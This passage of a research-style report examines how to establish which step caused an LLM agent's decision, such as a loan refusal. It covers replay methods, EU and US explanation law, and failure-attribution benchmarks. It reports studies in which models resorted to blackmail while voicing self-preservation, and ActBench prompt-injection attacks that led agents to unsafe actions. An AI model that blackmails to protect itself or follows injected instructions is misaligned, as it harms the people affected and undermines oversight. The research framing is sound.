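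Reusing randomness is also harder with a language model than with a four-step chain. A model can choose a token by drawing a random number and checking which token's probability range contains it. When an intervention changes the earlier text, the ranges move, so the same number may select a different token. In a simulation with 32 possible tokens and about 18 per cent of the probability shifted, reusing the number preserved the token 41 per cent of the time. The best possible method preserved it 82 per cent of the time, but it needs the full probabilities from both versions of the run. Both methods also need a record of the original randomness, which ordinary logs rarely include in a usable form.

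### Where the decision was made, and what made the difference

Mahale also compared two rules for choosing the responsible step across 60 runs of the chain. Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, because it was the last step at which resampling changed anything. Mahale's rule, which selects the step with the largest total effect under recorded randomness, selected the retrieval in 52 runs. The rules may have agreed on the other eight because the tool call did the opposite of the retrieval, which makes the retrieval's effect zero and the tool call's larger.

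Mahale does not conclude that Shah's rule is wrong. Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became inevitable, while the other rule finds the step whose own result made the difference. An engineer deciding where to add a final check would want to know the first. The refused applicant would probably prefer the second, because it points to the information that counted against them. Anyone who names "the step that caused the refusal" therefore has to specify which of these they mean.

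Neither rule works if resampling never changes anything. With *q* = 1, the tool call always copies the retrieval, so resampling the call always gives the recorded action and its effect is zero by every measure. Mahale recommends reporting both the effect and how often the action changed. The lending agent's temperature was only 0.2, so it might decline the same application 100 times out of 100. The address could still have influenced the decision. To test this, the lender would have to put a different address in the credit file and run the case again.

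### Changing what the agent remembers

Engineers often blame an agent's failure on something earlier in its history, such as a mistake it kept building on. They usually do this by reading finished transcripts and sorting the failures into categories. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such labels cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

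Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. Nearly 85 per cent of the unsafe actions followed malicious text that had arrived in a response from an online service. This doesn't show that the route is especially dangerous, because the benchmark's designers had used it in nearly 85 per cent of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the two researchers could not tell whether the route made any difference.

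They want researchers to restore the run to an intermediate point, change only the part of the history that they blame, and let the same agent continue. They describe four kinds of change, each of which the lender could use:

| Change to the history | Possible test in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Healed history: correct earlier errors | The agent had misread the income as £2,000, so the lender corrects the figure |
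| Provenance swap: keep the words but change who said them | The lender moves "income may be unreliable" from the agent's notes to the credit agency's report |
| Placebo history: substitute neutral text of the same length | The lender replaces a long correspondence to see whether length alone affected the decision |
| Counterfactual injection: add an error or outdated item | The lender inserts an old version of section 4.2 |

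Earlier experiments suggest that these changes can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite work in which Chen and colleagues gave models identical false claims but varied their apparent source. Models corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it appeared in the model's own thoughts. In another study, replacing nearly all of an 80-round history with cooperative moves raised one model's rate of cooperation from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent.

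Editing the history can create an impossible situation if the earlier mistake also changed the outside world. Suppose the agent misread the income and saved the wrong figure in the lender's database. If the lender corrects only the transcript, the agent's history will show one income and the database another. To test the full effect of the mistake, the lender has to correct both records or rerun the agent from a point before the mistake.

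Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard with two parts. First, anyone who claims that something in an agent's history made it fail should support the claim with interventions run on that case, or with a method that others have validated against such interventions. Otherwise, they should say that no intervention supports the claim. Second, they should measure how closely a restored run matches the original, since a faulty restoration could itself produce a difference. Of the studies Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, Shah's Causal Agent Replay comes closest to this standard, but Shah doesn't report that measurement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied the whole standard themselves, and their design for testing different histories remains unused.

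### Changes the agent would never have made

An intervention may show how an agent handles a strange situation instead of what happened in the original one. Mahale's direct effect has this problem. When the new retrieval returns 0, the investigator still holds the tool call at 1, a combination the agent would produce only one time in ten, or one time in a hundred with *q* = 0.99.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for written reasoning. They used scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning. Sentences that the researchers wrote themselves or copied from other runs barely changed the rate of blackmail, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. The researchers then resampled the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with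 a similar meaning. Sentences produced this way had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

An unnatural edit can therefore make influential reasoning look irrelevant. Jia and Mu's experiment with corrupted arithmetic may have this problem, since the models could have recognised some of the altered digits as mistakes. However, Macar and colleagues' main results concern decisions, not arithmetic.

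The lender's test is easier to keep realistic, because the lender can replace the applicant's address with another genuine address in the same format. The lender should also change the town and any other matching details, since an agent might decline an application just because the postcode and town disagree.

### When more than one thing would have been enough

Suppose a third lending agent declines anyone who has high debts or lives in the district, and an applicant meets both conditions. The agent would approve the loan only if both the debts and the postcode were changed, so an investigator who tests one change at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

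Shapley values don't fully solve this. Two factors each get half the credit whether either one alone guarantees a refusal or a refusal requires both. An applicant who hears that debts and postcode were "equally responsible" therefore cannot tell whether paying off the debts would have prevented the refusal. The lender would have to report the decision for each combination of the two factors.

Written reasoning often contains such redundancy. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still reach the right answer after researchers altered one important step, because other steps contained the information they needed. Resampling a step may also fail to remove its content. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes sentences so constrained by the earlier text that the replacement usually resembles the original.

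Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, so that they could measure the effect of its absence. In the blackmail scenarios, statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The interventions therefore gave little support for self-preservation as the motive, although a reader of the transcript would naturally have inferred it.

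Some influences have no decisive step. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took reasoning from a model that had seen a hint but never mentioned it. They gave the model the same question without the hint, along with the opening part of that reasoning. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. If an address influenced the lending agent in this way, there would be no good answer to the question of which sentence caused the refusal. The lender could still measure the influence by changing the address at the start.

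A failure may also have several repairs. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had language models suggest one corrected action for a failed run, then restored the run and let the original agent continue from there. In one 44-step run, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Correcting the email at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original action. Making the agent look up an order at step 34 led to success in three of five, compared with none with the original action. Because both corrections helped, it would be misleading to call either step the only cause.

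### The cost of running it again

Macar and colleagues ran 100 continuations for each sentence in the blackmail experiments. At that rate, examining 50 sentences of reasoning would take 5,000 continuations. Canale and Soulis used small models as agents partly to limit the computing required, and they estimate that each intervention on one of the most capable models would take ten to a hundred times as much.

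Testing whether the address affected the decision for one applicant takes far fewer runs. The lender could run the application 100 times with the real address and 100 times with a different one. If the agent declined about half the time, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The test could then detect a strong influence but could miss a weak one. If the agent almost always gave the same answer, fewer runs would be enough.

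The bigger difficulty is choosing what to change. An application with 20 fields has 190 pairs of fields and over a million combinations, so the lender cannot test them all. It needs a reason to suspect the address. The applicant might supply one, or the lender might find one in the agent's reasoning or with a probe. The lender can therefore use methods that don't establish a cause by themselves to choose which intervention to try.

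### How far researchers have tested the methods

Shah and Mahale checked their methods on artificial models because the right answer was known in advance. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in a method, but a chain of coin tosses is much simpler than an agent that reads documents and calls tools. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight, such as the slowest or those that produce the most text, have the largest causal effects. Mahale published the plan but did not run the experiment, because no suitable live system was available.

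Other researchers have run interventions on real language models, so the evidence is no longer entirely artificial. *REFLECT* tests a suspected error by correcting it and replaying the run, then uses the result to revise the diagnosis. *Before the Fall* compares an agent's chance of failure partway through a task with its chance at the start, using 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds, files and stock. The comparison helps distinguish a mistake made along the way from a task the agent was never likely to complete.

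Canale and Soulis provide more detailed evidence from 62 failures in a simulated online shop. To account for runs that recover by luck, they subtract the success rate when the agent's original action is kept from the rate when it is corrected. Replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7 per cent of the time. Corrections from the best-scoring model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the rate with the original action kept.

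These 62 cases were unusually suitable for the method because Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat on replay. When they tried a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three repeated failures, and none was stable enough to include. A lender may well have to explain a decision that the agent would make only half the time, and a correct explanation would have to include chance.

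Replacing a step with a better one also tests something slightly different from the original step's influence. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) marks a step as responsible if at least one of three suggested corrections turns failure into success. It reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but 354 of those were on tasks where a model predicted the result of the correction instead of the software executing it. Even when the software does execute a successful correction, the result shows only that a better action at that step would have been enough. A careful agent could rescue a run by correcting another agent's earlier mistake, so Canale and Soulis treat their score as a measure of useful intervention, separate from finding the original cause.

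## The view that people are owed grounds, not causes

A hundred reruns might show the applicant that the address made no difference, but not how to correct a wrong income figure or whom to ask for a second opinion. On this view, affected people need to know how to do those things. The lender should therefore tell the applicant which facts and rules support the refusal, who is responsible for it and how to contest it, and leave the model's inner workings to engineers.

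Courts work in roughly this way. A judge who rules against someone sets out the facts and the law behind the ruling. The losing side may suspect that the judge was tired or disliked their lawyer, but an appeal court checks whether the evidence supports the facts and whether the law supports the result.

The approach has practical advantages. The applicant can check the grounds with a calculator, the credit file and a copy of section 4.2. Stated grounds also commit the lender. If it refuses one person at 44 per cent, it will have to explain why it approved someone else at 46. Identifying a cause does not justify a decision, so proof that the address had produced the refusal would explain the decision without giving the lender a defence.

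The comparison with judges has limits, though. A judge with a financial interest in a case has to step aside, and an appeal court can overturn the ruling of a judge who doesn't, however good the written reasons. Courts can accept written reasons partly because they have separate rules against improper influence. A lending agent also decides thousands of cases with the same model, so a hidden tendency repeats across them. And the lender can rerun a case with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge.

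### Rationale, data and responsibility

Besides its rationale and data explanations, the ICO's guidance describes a responsibility explanation, which tells people who develops, manages and uses the system, and whom to contact for a human review of the decision.

The lender could take most of the rationale and the data from its log. It would need other files to establish responsibility, such as its contract with the model provider and its record of which manager approved the agent. An explanation of responsibility is often the most useful to the applicant, and the lender can write one without working out how the model reached its answer. For example, if the credit file lists someone else's debts, the applicant mainly needs to reach a person who can correct it.

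### What EU data protection law requires

Suppose the lender in the example also does business in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers significant decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22(3) gives them the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

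Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 15 covered the reasons for a particular decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An algorithm had rated a customer as financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract, and the company had refused to explain the rating, partly to protect trade secrets.

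According to BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation, the Court's ruling recognised a genuine right to an explanation of the individual decision. The company had to explain the procedure and principles behind the actual result concisely and intelligibly, in enough detail for the customer to exercise her other rights.

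The ruling largely fits the view that people need grounds, because the Court judged an explanation by what the person could do with it. Providing a mathematical formula would not have been enough. But the Court also suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling people how much a change in their data would have affected the result. That is a counterfactual, so a lender using a language model would have to run the case again with the changed data.

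The Court ruled that a company relying on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Evidence about causes could reach an independent expert this way even if the applicant never saw it.

### A right to an explanation before a duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act adds another right. According to *Article 86*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, people can demand an explanation from a deployer that used the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to make a significant decision about them. The right applies only if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

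Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a refusal that an agent makes entirely by itself will often fall under the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when a staff member makes the decision based on the agent's recommendation.

How much the deployer has to explain is open to dispute. On Mahale's narrow reading, the deployer must explain where the AI output entered the procedure and the substance of the human decision, but not how the system produced its output. The provider usually knows more about the model's internals, but owes the applicant nothing under this article. BEUC, which campaigned for the right and has an interest in a broad reading, wants the explanation to cover how the system used the person's information and reached the outcome. Mahale's reading is closer to the text, but the Court's emphasis on usable explanations gives BEUC a reasonable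 argument.

The logging rules were supposed to begin on the same day as Article 86. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them for credit systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The AI Act Service Desk's timeline also lists the new date.

| Provision of the AI Act | Requirement | Start date for credit systems |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | The deployer explains individual decisions on request | 2 August 2026 |
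| Article 12 | The system can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 18 | The provider keeps technical documentation for ten years | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 19 and 26 | The provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |

For sixteen months, the applicant may therefore have a right to an explanation under the AI Act, while the Act does not yet require the lender to keep the records needed to support it. Other laws may still require the lender to keep some of those records.

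The right to an explanation under Article 86 may be weaker than its start date suggests. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so a lender could argue that Article 86 applies to no systems before December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of systems already in use by then, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption would cover Article 86, so a lender that introduced its agent in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never owe an explanation. A court could reject either argument.

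When it begins, the logging duty will also leave open much of what logs must contain. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 12*, logs must support risk detection, monitoring after the system goes on the market and monitoring by the deployer. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Mahale points out that a credit system could meet these purposes without recording which retrieval, tool call or model step determined a disputed decision.

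Technical standards might fill the gap. The European standards bodies are drafting one on logging, prEN 18229-1, separately from the ISO/IEC draft. The public enquiry on prEN 18229-1 ran until 20 August 2026, but drafts at this stage are not public documents. The Commission's instructions for the logging standard are 32 words long and only require it to cover everything in Article 12. Mahale notes that the Act leaves the details to the standard, and the request for the standard refers back to the Act. In a draft dated September 2026, Mahale also reported finding no published standard that would let a company presume it complied with the Act.

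The retention periods are longer for general descriptions than for records of individual cases. *Article 18*, in the unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the ten-year period for documentation, which describes how the system works in general. Only the log describes what happened to one applicant, so someone who complained in the seventh month might find a complete description of the system and no trace of the refusal. Banks may have to keep logs for longer, because Article 19 in the same copy places financial institutions' logs under their existing record-keeping rules, but Mahale observes that nobody designed those rules for finding causes.

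The Act does address causes in its rules on serious incidents, which can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Once someone reports such an incident, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This duty has applied since August 2026. EU lawmakers thus gave individuals a right to something close to grounds and left causes to investigators, although they did not specify what records the investigators would use.

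### Specific reasons in US credit law

American law comes closer to giving applicants a right to know the cause of a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be the principal ones. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

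The official interpretation of Regulation B has long required the reasons in a lender's refusal notice to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". High debts relative to income are a standard reason on these notices. But if the lender refused principally because of the address, a notice that cited only the debts would be inaccurate, even though the debts were high enough to justify a refusal.

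Lenders can follow the rule more easily with a conventional score, because they can see which factors lost the applicant the most points. An agent that reads the whole credit file assigns no points, and saying that it "considered" everything in the file would not identify the principal reasons. The statute itself requires specific reasons, so a lender that uses a language model has to give them whether or not regulators keep any particular guidance on AI in force.

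### The notice that the applicant would receive

A lender that wanted to cover the rationale, the data and the responsibility might send the notice below. The right-hand column shows which parts of it the six-line log can support.

| Sentence in the notice | Does the log support it? |
|---|---|
| "We have declined your application for a loan of £12,000 over four years." | Yes. It contains the application and the refusal. |
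| "An AI system made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it." | Partly. It shows the agent recording the refusal and no review, but staff might record reviews elsewhere. |
| "The system received your application form and your credit file." | Yes. |
| "Your credit file lists debt payments of £1,100 a month, which is 44 per cent of the monthly income of £2,500 on your form." | Yes, but it cannot show that the credit file is correct. |
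| "Under section 4.2 of our policy, we normally decline if debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income." | Yes, if the lender stored the wording as well as the document's identifier. |
| "We declined your application for this reason." | No. It shows only that the agent entered "section 4.2" as the reason. |
| "We considered making an exception but found no grounds for one." | No. The summary of the reasoning mentions no exception. |
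| "The area where you live played no part in the decision." | No. The agent received the address, and no entry shows whether it mattered. |
| "Our head of lending is responsible for this decision." | No. The lender has to establish this from other records. |
| "You can correct these figures, send us more information or ask a member of staff to decide again." | No. This is a promise about what the lender will do. |

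The sentences about responsibility and review can be reliable without support from the log. The claims about the reason, the exception and the area are riskier, because an applicant would probably assume that the lender had checked them. A more careful lender could write, "The system recorded section 4.2 as its reason, and we have checked that section 4.2 supports a refusal." The lender would leave out the sentence about the area unless it had tested whether a different address changed the result.

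That wording states the grounds accurately, but it may not help the applicant decide what to do next. Forty per cent of £2,500 is £1,000, so a reasonable person might pay off enough debt to cut their repayments by £100 a month and apply again. This would probably work if the debt ratio had decided the outcome, but if the address had decided it, the applicant would be refused again after spending money on the wrong remedy.

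### Who authorised the agent

The notice names the head of lending, but the log has no entry connecting that person to the refusal. The log's last line shows that the agent called the tool for recording decisions. A permission setting might show that the software allowed the call. Neither shows who decided that the agent could refuse applications without a human, up to what amount, or under which version of the policy.

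Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined how well public documents describe this side of agents. They coded 63 sources. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each source described each function clearly, partly or not at all.

| Function | Documents that described it clearly, out of 63 |
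|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 |
| The limits of the agent's authority | 17 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for people to contest an action | 1 |

Only one document clearly described a way to contest an action, and it was about contestable AI in general rather than agents. Shi and DiFranzo argue that many traces are made for developers who want to reproduce a failure, and can be complete for that purpose but inadequate for a dispute. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the message.

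These figures describe public documents, not companies' own logs, so they do not show how often real traces omit an authorisation. Companies may also have unpublished controls. Most of the sources were research papers with other aims, and one person did the primary coding. But the pattern was similar in the research papers and the other documents, and the loan log shows how easily the gap can arise. An engineer investigating a failed tool call has little need for the name of the manager who approved the tool.

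Lenders could fix this fairly cheaply by giving each refusal an identifier linked to the policy version, the manager who approved the agent's authority and the team that handles complaints. The applicant would quote the identifier, and staff would know which record to open. Shi and DiFranzo warn against keeping everything, because detailed logs expose private information to people who do not need it. They suggest separate views for developers, auditors and affected people, all tied to the same action.

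Article 12 of the AI Act already contains a limited version of this idea. It requires logs for remote biometric identification to identify the people who verified the result, but it sets no equivalent requirement for loan decisions.

### True grounds and discrimination

The view is hardest to defend when an applicant suspects discrimination. Suppose that 200 applicants have debt payments above 40 per cent of income, and half of them live in one district. The agent refuses all 100 applicants from that district but approves 30 of the other 100 as exceptions.

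The lender sends 170 notices. Each gives the correct debt ratio and cites a real rule that supports refusal, so a reviewer who checked any one notice against the policy on appeal would find nothing wrong. Yet if the agent had treated the district's residents like other applicants, about 30 more of them would have received loans, assuming the two groups were otherwise similar.

Discrimination law does not usually protect people based on the district they live in. But if most of the district's residents belong to an ethnic minority, the pattern could be evidence of unlawful discrimination. The applicant would then be complaining that the lender applied the rule strictly to some people and leniently to others, and a notice that cites the rule does not address that complaint.

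A defender of grounds could ask for the notice to also give the grounds for refusing an exception. This would help if the lender had a consistent policy on exceptions. But if the lender let the agent decide on exceptions, the agent could produce a plausible reason for each refusal, and the same problem would arise with those reasons.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom BEUC quotes, offers a better standard, which is that an explanation must show people what they need to see to use a particular right. Someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors the decision used. Grounds are enough for an applicant whose credit file contains another person's debts, but not for one who believes the lender would have made an exception for someone with a different address.

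That applicant would struggle to investigate alone, because each person sees only their own notice. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can go through the authorities that supervise AI systems to get access to documents created under the Act. The European Union also now allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias, although the provision does not oblige them to look for it.

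Discrimination law can make a company account for causes that a claimant cannot observe. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, if a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the company has to prove that it did not discriminate. The difference between 100 refusals and 70 might be such a fact. To rebut the presumption, the lender would need to show why the agent made exceptions for some applicants and not others, which 170 accurate notices would not do. It could, for example, rerun the disputed applications with different addresses, if it had kept enough of the record.

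## Can a reader of the transcript find the cause?

The lender would not need to rerun disputed applications if a careful reader could find the cause in the transcripts it already has. People who think a good record is enough expect that a reader often can, while those who trust only interventions can point to the income agent and the postcode agent. Those two agents left identical logs, which shows that reading can fail but not how often.

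The best evidence comes from a task called failure attribution. A judge, usually a language model, reads the log of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure. If several agents worked together, the judge also names the one responsible.

### How researchers set the right answer

In most tests, the reader has to find the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. Suppose the lending agent misreads an income of £2,500 as £2,000. For the applicant with debt payments of £1,100, the ratio comes out at 55 per cent instead of 44. Both are above the 40 per cent limit, so correcting the mistake probably wouldn't change the decision. For someone with debt payments of £900, the same mistake raises the ratio from 36 per cent to 45, which is over the limit, so it is probably decisive.

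Some researchers ask experts to read each log and choose the step that caused the failure. But that step is defined counterfactually, and Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that annotators can't check the counterfactual, because they have no perfect replacement for the suspect action and can't regenerate the rest of the run. A test that uses the annotators' labels therefore compares one reader's judgement with another's. Failures in complex tasks also often come from several compounding errors, so correcting any one of them might not be enough, and experts can reasonably disagree about which step to blame.

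Other researchers create the failure. They replay a successful run up to a certain step, insert one error, let the agent continue, and keep the run if it now fails. They know where the error is without asking an expert. This is stronger evidence of a cause, although an agent that sometimes fails anyway might have failed on the second run without the inserted error. Inserted errors may also differ from the ones agents make on their own.

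### Short logs, long logs and fuller traces

Who&When, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, relies on expert annotation and contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 126 of these runs have at most ten turns, while the other 58 average 52 turns and go up to 130.

The best published scores at the time were 53.5 per cent for naming the agent, by judges that read the whole log at once, and 14.2 per cent for naming the step, by judges that went through the log one step at a time. Both scores are averages over the short and long runs, and over versions of the test in which the judge did or did not know the correct answer to the original task. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing a step at random is right 16.4 per cent of the time on the short runs and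 5.8 per cent on the long ones, so the first judges were not far above chance at finding the step.

TRAIL, also from 2025, tests something different. Its human annotators marked errors in traces and sorted them into detailed types, which Yeh and colleagues describe as covering reasoning, planning and execution. A judge could do well on such a test by spotting mistakes without knowing which of them decided the outcome. For the applicant with payments of £1,100, the judge would be right to mark the misread income, even though that mistake did not decide the outcome.

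Who&When's logs contain only what each agent produced. If an agent's note gives the income as £2,000, a reader of such a log can't tell whether the agent misread the form or received the wrong figure from another agent. TraceElephant (2026) also keeps the context around each step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites TraceElephant as showing that access to complete traces can substantially improve accuracy. A lender that logs only its agent's outputs loses this benefit.

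TraceElephant remains difficult. The best method that Jin and colleagues tested found the right step in 35.7 per cent of runs from one of its systems and 27.0 per cent from another. Some scores on TraceElephant also don't measure how well methods work with fuller traces, because researchers may remove the additional context before testing. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* removes it so that the runs match the format of Who&When's.

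A judge can also be given more than a trace. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which lets a model run code and tests while it investigates a failed software task. The model chooses a category of failure, such as an agent mistake or a defect in the task, which is easier than naming a step. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, human annotators agreed with one another at 0.929, and the best version of AutoTriage reached 0.833. Running code helped some models more than others.

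### Scores in 2026

*Who&When Pro* (2026) uses injected errors. It contains 12,326 failed runs based on 26 existing benchmarks and covers images and video as well as text. Some newer methods score far higher on it than on the original Who&When. The table shows how often each method named exactly the right step.

| Method | Tested by | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs | Who&When Pro, text |
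|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Jin and colleagues | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | Jin and colleagues | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% | not tested |

The research groups used different selections of runs, so small differences between their scores mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, in which a single long run changes the long-run score by 3.6 percentage points. Scores also depend heavily on the procedure. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on Who&When Pro fell from 63.6 to 33.3 per cent when it read the whole log at once.

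*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score on the original benchmark among these autumn studies, 52.7 per cent over the short and long runs together. Its method, DeFA, also scored 80.3 per cent on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. DeFA has a language model work out which steps used material from which earlier ones, pick out suspicious steps, and trace where each problem came from and what it affected. The model then judges whether a correct action at each suspicious step would have made the run succeed.

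In one of their examples, several agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that listed *Demon Slayer* tenth. At step 16, another agent left that film out of the top ten and included the one below it. The answer at step 19 was then five films instead of six. DeFA attributed the error to step 16, as the annotators had. A reader can be confident of this because the table is in the log and anyone can redo the count. The cause of the loan refusal is harder to establish because no calculation leads from "44 per cent" and "normally decline" to a refusal.

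In ReCast, Jin and colleagues run the log through a language model, collect the activations for each step, and train a small network on labelled runs to pick out the decisive step. The network scored 91.4 per cent on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from the same benchmark. For the original Who&When, they trained it on a separate collection of their own.

Results can also depend on what counts as the right answer. Yeh and colleagues trained a detector called OAT on only 100 successful runs, and it flags steps that deviate from the patterns in those runs. They counted every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure as a right answer, and by that standard OAT beat judges based on leading language models. When Jin and colleagues used OAT to find the single decisive step, it was right in 9.7 per cent of Who&When's short runs, which is worse than choosing at random.

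### High scores without checking

A judge might also score well by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. Xu and Gao (2026) looked for such cues in three benchmarks in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. In one run, an agent playing a text game said a book was ready to be placed, although an earlier step had recorded that the book was not there. Recognising this mistake should require comparing the two steps.

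Xu and Gao built a simple classifier that scored each step on its words alone and could not compare steps. It found the injected error in all 311 runs by this game-playing agent, and in 95.2 per cent of 3,276 runs by a second agent. It relied most on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now".

The game runs also contained a cruder cue, because the software stopped recording the agent's written reasoning after injecting the error, although the agent continued. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error in 310 of the 311 runs. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, found it in only 58.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 per cent.

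Xu and Gao then trained two small language models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored at least 99.7 per cent. When the researchers filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text, the smaller model lost about 98 points and the larger one lost between 31 and 36. The untrained judges lost at most 9 points, so they were evidently not relying on where the reasoning stopped, but they still missed more than 40 per cent of the errors.

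These results cast doubt on very high scores from systems trained on injected errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". But a high score on the game runs may show only that a system has learned the cue. Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, so nobody knows how much of its 91.4 per cent score depends on similar cues.

Their results on AFTraj are more relevant to a deployer. This dataset mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced on their own. Each judge read a run as it unfolded and had to flag the first faulty turn when it occurred.

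| Judge | Injected errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads only the current turn's words | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier that reads a small model's activations | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier tied with GPT-4.1 overall only because about two-thirds of the test cases were injected failures. On natural failures, the kind a lender would have to explain, GPT-4.1 was right almost three times as often. Part of the difference may be due to subject matter, since every coding failure in the test was injected and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of task. Still, the two untrained language models found just over half of the natural failures by reading alone, far more than one would expect from the 2025 headline figure.

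### What a judge's activations contain

Zheng and colleagues asked whether a model that names the wrong step might still contain information about the right one. In October 2026, they reported tests on seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran Who&When's logs through each model, took the activations at the last token of every step, and trained linear probes to separate the labelled step from the others.

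The probes did much better than the models' own answers. Qwen 7B, the largest model in the test, named the right step in at most 14.3 per cent of the short runs across three prompting methods. A probe on its activations reached 47.6 per cent. On the long runs, the figures were 7.1 and 28.6 per cent.

The researchers then tried to get this information into the answer. They used labelled runs to find the parts of the network's attention mechanism, called heads, that usually focused on the faulty step. On a new log, they picked a step by a vote across these heads, then strengthened the signal for that step in the heads that most influenced the answer. Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs rose to 30.2 per cent. This is better evidence than the probes alone that the models contained information that their answers did not reflect, because changing the activations changed the answer.

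Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, which goes further than the evidence. They trained the probes on the annotators' choices, so a probe may have learned what annotators tend to blame, such as a certain style of message. Even a perfect probe would repeat the annotators' mistakes about the cause. The activations also come from the judge, which may not be the same model as the agent that failed.

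### When an accurate label says nothing about the cause

Many studies of agents' failures sort them into categories instead of naming a step, and the labels can all be accurate without identifying a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite MAST, a study that identified 14 types of failure in 150 traces. MAST reports that one type, failures of verification, appeared frequently even in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run does not show that it made the run fail.

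Their analysis of ActBench, the collection of attacks on agents, quantifies the same problem. They labelled each test case by which of two channels carried the malicious text. One was responses from online services, and the other combined local files, stored memory and tool descriptions.

| | Online services | Local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled test cases | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Attack runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
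| Successful attacks | 7,810 (84.9%) | 1,389 (15.1%) |
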